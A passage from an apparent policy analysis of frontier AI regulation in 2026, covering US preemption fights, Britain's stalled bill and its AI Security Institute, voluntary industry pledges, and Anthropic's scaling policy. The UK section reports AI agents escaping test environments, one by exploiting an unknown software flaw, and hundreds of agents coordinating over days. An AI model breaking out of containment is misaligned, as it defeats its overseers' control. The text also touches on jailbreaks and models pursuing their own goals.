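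This criticism applies poorly to the frontier laws. They share a compute threshold, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, as long as it counts everything each state defines as an incident. Audits could become a problem if several states required separate ones under different standards, but so far only Illinois requires any.

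The objection is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI companies. A small business that buys one hiring tool may have no lawyer to compare state definitions.

Fiefia, who sat on the same panel as Schruers, replied that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. This applies learning by use to the laws themselves. Illinois's audits, for instance, should show how much auditing costs and whether it finds anything. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, accepted that a federal standard could bring consistency but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

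### Federal preemption in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law that preempts, or overrides, state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

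In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC responded that the agency has no power to do this, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Bills in Congress have moved toward a compromise. A bipartisan House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

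On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline, but not the full text, of a bill that would let stricter state laws survive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in that month's elections, so this version will have a better chance in the House from January, but Trump could still veto it.

A freeze on state laws that added no federal duties would meet this reference's definition of deferral. It would suspend duties that companies already follow, such as SB 53's incident reports. If a three-year freeze began in January 2027, Illinois's first audits could not take place until 2030, two years late. Congress would have less reason to act, because companies that wanted relief from differing state rules would already have it. The industry would also be larger when the freeze ended and, by Callander's argument, better able to block new laws. The freeze would also cut off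 the reports and audits meant to inform the next law, leaving regulators less informed.

Even if Congress needs time to write a good national law, as supporters of preemption can argue, it can let state laws apply until federal duties start. SB 53 already has such an arrangement for incident reports. California's emergency services office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true. The June draft offered federal audits in exchange for freezing state laws. Whether that was a good bargain depended on how strong the audits would have been compared with the state laws they displaced.

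### The tests applied

| Test | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Strong in Illinois: audits from 2028. Weak in California: yearly advice on definitions | Exact dates, but legislators moved the start twice |
| Default | Fairly strong: duties apply unless legislators, Congress or a court intervenes | Weak: a simple majority replaced the 2024 law, and enforcement now waits on new rules |
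| Use of time | Good: an expert report after the veto, auditor standards before Illinois's audits | Mixed: long negotiations, mostly about removing duties |
| Present effect | Moderate: California's law applies, the others start in 2027 | None before 2027 |
| Outside check | Weak until 2028, then stronger, though developers hire their own auditors | Weak: no required assessments, one enforcer |
| Record | Stricter since SB 53, but still lighter than SB 1047 | Each major revision delayed or loosened the law |

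The result of the record test depends on which bill is the starting point. The frontier laws have become stricter each year since SB 53, but they have restored only part of SB 1047, the earlier bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Audit requirements returned two years after that veto. Supporters of small steps can fairly answer that a vetoed bill protects nobody. Their case would be stronger if any of the three states with frontier laws had since restored SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

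Polis's reservations when he signed Colorado's 2024 law were a better clue to its future than its exact start date. By asking for changes as he signed, he signaled that the law might not take effect as enacted, and companies that expected a rewrite had little reason to prepare. The new start date may be more secure because Colorado's legislature does not return until 11 January 2027, ten days after the law takes effect, so postponing it in advance would require another special session.

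## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

The British government promised a law on frontier models in July 2024 but has yet to publish a draft. The EU and Colorado, by contrast, passed laws and then postponed them. Britain has meanwhile built up the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and is the best-funded government body of its kind in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

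### How the bill kept slipping

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a policy white paper that proposed relying on existing regulators instead of a new AI law. Each regulator would apply the principles of safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions in its own field, using the laws it already enforced. The medicines regulator would handle diagnostic software, for example. Critics said this approach relied on the goodwill of AI companies. One told PoliticsHome in 2024 that ministers should not wait for companies to stop cooperating before legislating, because a law would take a year or longer to pass.

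Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's planned laws, was vaguer, stating that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Lord Holmes, a peer who had introduced his own AI bill, recalls that wording in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. He writes that people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024, followed by a consultation, and that neither had appeared by March 2026.

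The government repeated its commitment at London Tech Week in June 2025, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. On 18 July an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark did not commit to this and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords much the same answer in October.

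That autumn a witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year, and that ministers described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament transcript). Some of those future models have since been released. In December an MP complained in the Commons that no AI bill would come in that session of Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The next session opened in May 2026 with a bill on regulating for growth but no frontier AI bill. The growth bill includes "sandboxes" in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

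On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, updated Parliament after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems. He listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, new security advice, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services such as health and energy, but did not mention a frontier AI bill (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement on a bill under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July.

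The government also refused to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or neutralise the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower national security measures.

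On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He announced plans to amend the cyber bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the plans for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

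Burnham gave a stronger warning on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous "tipping point" because it might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he *asked* AI companies to be transparent. It mentions the cyber bill several times but never mentions a frontier AI bill.

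### The defence of incremental regulation

Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism*, defends the white paper's approach against the EU's AI Act, arguing that Britain should refine its own approach rather than copy the EU's. He objects to what he calls compartmentalised risk classification, in which the law sorts AI systems into fixed categories and attaches duties to each. He thinks this regulates some harmless systems too heavily and some dangerous ones too lightly, and adapts poorly when risks change. He would give regulators a general principle for judging risk and let them apply it in context.

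In the hiring software example, if complaints showed that automated video interviews marked down applicants with speech impairments, a British regulator could revise its guidance under existing law without first deciding whether every recruitment tool was high-risk. Gikay also expects lower compliance costs to encourage useful products, though he acknowledges that British companies selling in the EU must follow EU law anyway. The EU later needed a new law just to move its start dates, which gives some support to his worry about rigidity.

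According to the UK Parliament's transcript, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, told a committee that the white paper's real choice was between existing regulators and a new one. Some existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, already cover the whole economy, so "sector regulation" leaves fewer gaps than the name suggests.

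But regulators need people who can study the evidence if they are to learn from it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it. The Tony Blair Institute likes the approach's flexibility but finds in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that many regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise.

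### What existing regulators don't cover

Better-funded regulators would still mostly oversee the *use* of AI. Companies train and test a frontier model, and may use it internally for months, before any hospital, bank or employer uses it. No British regulator has the job of supervising that stage.

Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents of summer 2026 arose in testing or development environments. In one, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days, and in another, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Regulation at the point of use could have done little to prevent them, because the systems were not yet in ordinary use. Narayan added that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, developers knew how to protect their tests and still failed to do it, which is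 a good argument for making those practices compulsory.

Gikay doesn't answer this objection in his defence. He leaves general-purpose models for separate analysis and is sceptical of warnings about extinction, partly because some of the executives who issued these warnings could benefit from rules that hurt their competitors. Someone could accept everything he says about hiring software and still want a narrow law for frontier developers. Labour promised roughly that kind of law, and never proposed to replace the sector regulators.

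### Capacity without a law

AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later changed its name. It grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million in start-up funding earlier that year. Its annual budget is now about $80 million, based on the statement in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that its American counterpart's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget. The latest Budget added £500 million, split among cyber defence, the protection of public services and testing frontier AI.

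Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Institutes in several other countries use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

Like METR, AISI tracks the length of task that models can reliably complete, and one of its 2026 evaluations does so for hacking. Results published in May showed this length doubling every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of the trend. AISI had earlier estimated eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Tasks get about 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five. At the faster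 rate, they would have become about sixteen times longer between the end of 2024, when the draft bill was expected, and Narayan's September update.

A capability threshold depends on this sort of evidence, but Britain has no such threshold in law. Narayan cited the finding in Parliament, but no developer had to act on it.

Testing carries its own risks. One of the summer's incidents occurred at AISI, in an evaluation that deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began tightening its controls.

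### Seventeen days without access

AISI depends on companies to let it test their models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given AISI access before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. Access later became more routine but was never guaranteed. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had limited that model to American organisations.

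On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, following talks with the US government and the companies. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* records that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October. The 2024 critic had worried that companies would withdraw their cooperation, but this time the pressure came from another government.

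AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. AISI also cannot block a release. If it finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do. With no frontier law in place, Narayan (2026) could only urge companies in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

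A statute could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, much as the software executive Stuart Harvey has suggested for transparency, but that condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not offered there. An American company facing conflicting British and American demands might launch later in Britain, or not at all. Britain would have more influence over development on its own territory, including at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

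There is also a case for keeping AISI voluntary, because a company may show more to a research partner than to a regulator that can use the findings against it. Parliament could preserve some of that trust by leaving the testing to AISI and giving another body the power to demand access or stop a release, though companies would still know that the other body might get the results.

### The tests applied

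| Test | The promised frontier AI bill |
|---|---|
| Next step | Weak: no current date for a draft, and no stated condition that would produce one |
| Default | Weak: if nobody acts, developers never come under the promised duties |
| Use of time | Strong: a well-funded institute with skilled staff and published results |
| Present effect | Moderate: AISI finds flaws before release, but developers need not fix them |
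| Outside check | Mixed: expert testers from outside the companies, who see only what the companies share |
| Record | Weak: neither the expected draft nor the consultation appeared |

Britain scores well on use of time but poorly on next step and default because it built expertise without establishing authority over developers. Ministers needed only money and recruitment to build AISI, whereas a bill would force them to decide what to require of developers. Callander would have assigned that authority early. California did nearly the opposite of Britain, imposing duties on developers without a comparable testing institute.

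AISI probably reduces the harm done while Britain waits for a law, but its effect on the chance of getting one is less clear. It gives ministers evidence they would otherwise lack. For example, in a letter to Burnham on 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But it also gives ministers something to point to when MPs ask for a law. When an MP asked in May how the government was ensuring responsible development, Narayan named the institute first, as Westminster Brief records. Nearly four in five people wanted an AI regulator in YouGov polling cited by City AM, so a lack of public support does not obviously explain the delay.

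The G20 compact is planned for November 2027, but it would be an international agreement rather than a domestic law. It will also be hard to reach because President Trump rejects international guardrails. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027. If the critic's estimate of a year or longer is right, a bill introduced in early 2027 might not pass before 2028.

A published draft with a timetable would improve the score for the next step, as would a clear condition, such as a commitment to introduce the bill if a developer releases a major model without letting AISI test it. An Act whose duties started on a fixed date unless Parliament voted to stop them would do even more to improve the score for the default. If AISI lost access again and ministers still proposed no law, deferral would become the more likely explanation. If records showed that developers had repeatedly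 delayed releases because of AISI's findings, that would suggest Britain needs the statute less than its critics think.

The cyber bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, will be an earlier sign. Polo warned that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of an attack. If the final amendment also requires AI developers to report incidents, they will have at least one of the binding duties that Labour promised.

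## Voluntary pledges by many companies, from Seoul to the White House

On 21 May 2024, two months before Labour promised Britain a frontier AI law, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Most of the leading American developers signed, along with France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later.

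### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to decide in advance what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised to publish these thresholds and plans in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

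This wording leaves companies a lot of room. Each one sets its own thresholds, with advice from outsiders such as its home government, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The pledge also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that none of its models need a framework. The text is fairly strict, though, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

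### What happened at the deadline

As of September 2024, four companies had published a framework and thirteen signatories had not, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia was not on that list but published a framework afterwards.

| Position in late 2025 | Signatories |
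|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Other document published | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen companies. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

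*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

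The thresholds were especially weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Such thresholds fall short of the Seoul text, because nobody can assess whether a model has breached them. The companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead.

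These scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly and a company that ignored its excellent framework would score well. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. SaferAI, the organisation behind the benchmark, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

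### Longer frameworks, weaker promises to stop

xAI gives the clearest example of a company loosening its framework. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. As Stelling and colleagues also note, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised to share its results.

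Several companies' later frameworks were more detailed but looser on the most demanding promise made in Seoul, to pause development near a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The reviewers also concluded that the first four of these companies had weakened or dropped their earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

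The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its reviewers may be stricter than others. A company can have good reasons to change its commitments, which is why the Seoul text allows revisions with published explanations. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its pledge. Several companies judge risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still follow their own frameworks.

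### The 2023 pledge to the White House

An earlier pledge shows how companies behave when there is no deadline. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to monitor them.

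*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors scored every company independently. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, with an average of 53.3% and a median of 50%.

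The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. Each company was scored on three indicators, making 48 in total, and no company met all three. The five companies that scored above zero could therefore have met at most ten of the 48, or 20.8%.

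The overall average should not be read as a rate of compliance. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that generate either. Companies scored zero for anything they kept private, including security measures they may have had good reason to keep secret. Wang and colleagues also cannot tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen reported what their models can do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

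### Why a deadline moves some companies

The Seoul deadline probably did speed up publication, since the number of frameworks rose from four in the earlier count to eleven on METR's list. A framework takes little effort to write, and anyone could see which companies had failed to produce one. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that public ratings influence companies most when reputation affects their hiring or their relations with regulators. Large American developers compete hard for researchers and deal with regulators constantly. Public comparison also seems to have made some of them more open. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025.

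This pressure is weaker on companies whose customers, recruits and regulators pay little attention to Western watchdogs. Three of the six signatories without a framework are Chinese (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). Some of the six may also have decided that their models were too far from the frontier for the pledge to apply. Cohere, Naver and Magic are not counted among the absentees because they published frameworks, but those frameworks received the three lowest scores from Stelling and colleagues.

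A public list pressures companies to do whatever it counts. Withholding a finished model is far more expensive than publishing a document, and a better grade will rarely make up for the lost sales. Outsiders also have a hard time noticing when a company should have stopped, especially if its threshold is vague.

Some companies would probably have met the pledges anyway. In the White House study, the first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was closer to what the first group already did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. The guidance may have helped, but the forum may also attract companies that already do this work.

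### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page description of four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check the controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

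Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it has no legal force. In June he had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord as a move in the other direction, toward what Trump called "self-policing".

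Compared with the Seoul pledge, the Accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee. But its four points contain no danger thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A company could therefore pass with controls that work as designed but are too weak to catch a dangerous ability.

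Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet to develop standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangements for auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is reasonable because companies can choose auditors who are unlikely to cause trouble. The independence standards in California's new registry of AI auditors could help if the signatories chose to use them.

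The four points had no dates. On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same day to review compliance.

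If they keep these dates, the auditor requirement will change some companies more than others. Before the Accord, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic 75% on its promises of outside audit and review, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each.

### A model for law or a substitute for it?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can point out that SB 53 turned the safety framework into a legal requirement. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories must give one to the AI Office. Lawmakers can more easily require a document that a dozen companies have already written than invent a new one. The law also seems to have improved the voluntary frameworks, since leading developers expanded theirs as the legal deadlines approached.

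However, California copied the document but left out its most demanding promise, which was to withhold a model that exceeds the thresholds. The prospect of fines may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

Critics argue that pledges give governments an excuse not to legislate. When the Seoul commitments appeared, a reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules. It replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yet some developers had reportedly still not given AISI the early access they promised in 2023.

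That reply fits the critics' argument, but it is weak evidence that the pledge prevented a law. Labour promised legislation two months later, and the Seoul commitments do not explain why it never published a bill. In the United States, Trump was already fighting state AI laws in 2025, well before the Accord. The Accord did not end work in Congress either, since Representative Trahan published the outline of her bill in November. The Accord's own text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

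Some places legislated after the same pledges and others did not, which suggests that local politics mattered more than the pledges. It is also hard to tell whether pledges displaced legislation, because the evidence would be a bill that nobody introduced.

### The tests applied

| Test | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Mixed: a firm date for frameworks, but companies judge their own thresholds | Fairly strong until 31 January 2027, with nothing dated after that |
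| Default | Weak: no penalty for a company that does nothing | Weak: the same |
| Use of time | Moderate: more frameworks, few measurable thresholds | Too early to judge |
| Present effect | Moderate: written procedures for deciding on releases | Unclear until auditors start work |
| Outside check | Mixed: anyone can read a framework, few can check compliance | Potentially better, but companies choose the auditors |
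| Record | Weak: six signatories without a framework, and looser promises to pause | Mixed: most signers did fairly well on the 2023 pledge but loosened later ones |

Five of the Accord's six signatories also signed the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in the study by Wang and colleagues. This is some reason to expect them to hire auditors on time, since doing so is visible and fairly cheap. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back a profitable model after a bad audit, which the Accord does not require.

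The Accord's four points only require reports to the board committee, so outsiders will learn more if the companies name their auditors and publish at least a summary of the audit findings. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the interagency group he announced on 4 October, is expected to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. If it recommends making the audits compulsory, the Accord will at least have a next step after January.

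## Anthropic, from a promise to pause to a six-week training delay

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised to withhold dangerous models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, but in November it announced that it had postponed a major training run.

### From capability to safeguard to delay

Anthropic's promise was an if-then commitment, a type of pledge Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. The primer's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

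The commitment starts with a "tripwire" capability, in this case the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and access to the model, then compare their results with those of a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that test, because it would involve making real weapons. Testers can instead set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than helping to build a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but doing well doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

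Once a model has the capability, the developer must ensure that users cannot reliably get the advice, even with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse). It must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, since anyone with the weights can undo that training. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests showed that the tripwire was near.

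Karnofsky expects this to reduce risk without slowing development needlessly, because harmless models would not need the safeguards. People who expect dangerous models soon can also accept the same commitment as people who think such models are decades away, since the first group will expect safeguards soon and the second will expect little more than testing. A company that knows which safeguards it will need can hire security staff in advance. He also hoped that companies would find out by trial and error which rules were practical, so that regulators could later adopt them.

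The compromise is vulnerable to time inconsistency, because people who think danger is near accept fewer restrictions today in return for a promise the company can later withdraw.

### The promise in practice

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic called these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. An ASL-2 model might give some instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic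 harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise was always conditional. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby put the world at serious risk.

That second version took effect on 15 October 2024, and Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year alongside it. Anthropic's online list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes the shortfalls the company found. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

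Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay that outsiders would probably never have learned of otherwise, which counts in its favour. But it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that three months led to rushed work. It also concluded that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence and would rely on rough estimates.

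The promise first visibly delayed a commercial release in February 2025. Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help users make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes strong pressure to release it, as competitors were launching models and Chief Executive Dario Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, a delay he called "painful". They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared.

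On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not established that it had. The safeguards included classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security for the model's weights.

This is the best evidence that the promise worked as Karnofsky intended. Anthropic had published plans for these defences seven months earlier, and they were ready when a model needed them, so the company did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

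### Do companies move the triggers?

Eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only threats the standard excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before it became binding.

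The timing supports a common objection to if-then commitments, that companies reinterpret their triggers once a model gets close. In another example, Anthropic set a threshold in March 2025 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, the company would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

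Anthropic has also adjusted triggers since then. In April 2026 it clarified that a threshold based on doubling the rate of AI progress referred to the models' overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. The company said this did not significantly change the policy. But researchers can become twice as productive without making models improve twice as fast, so Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

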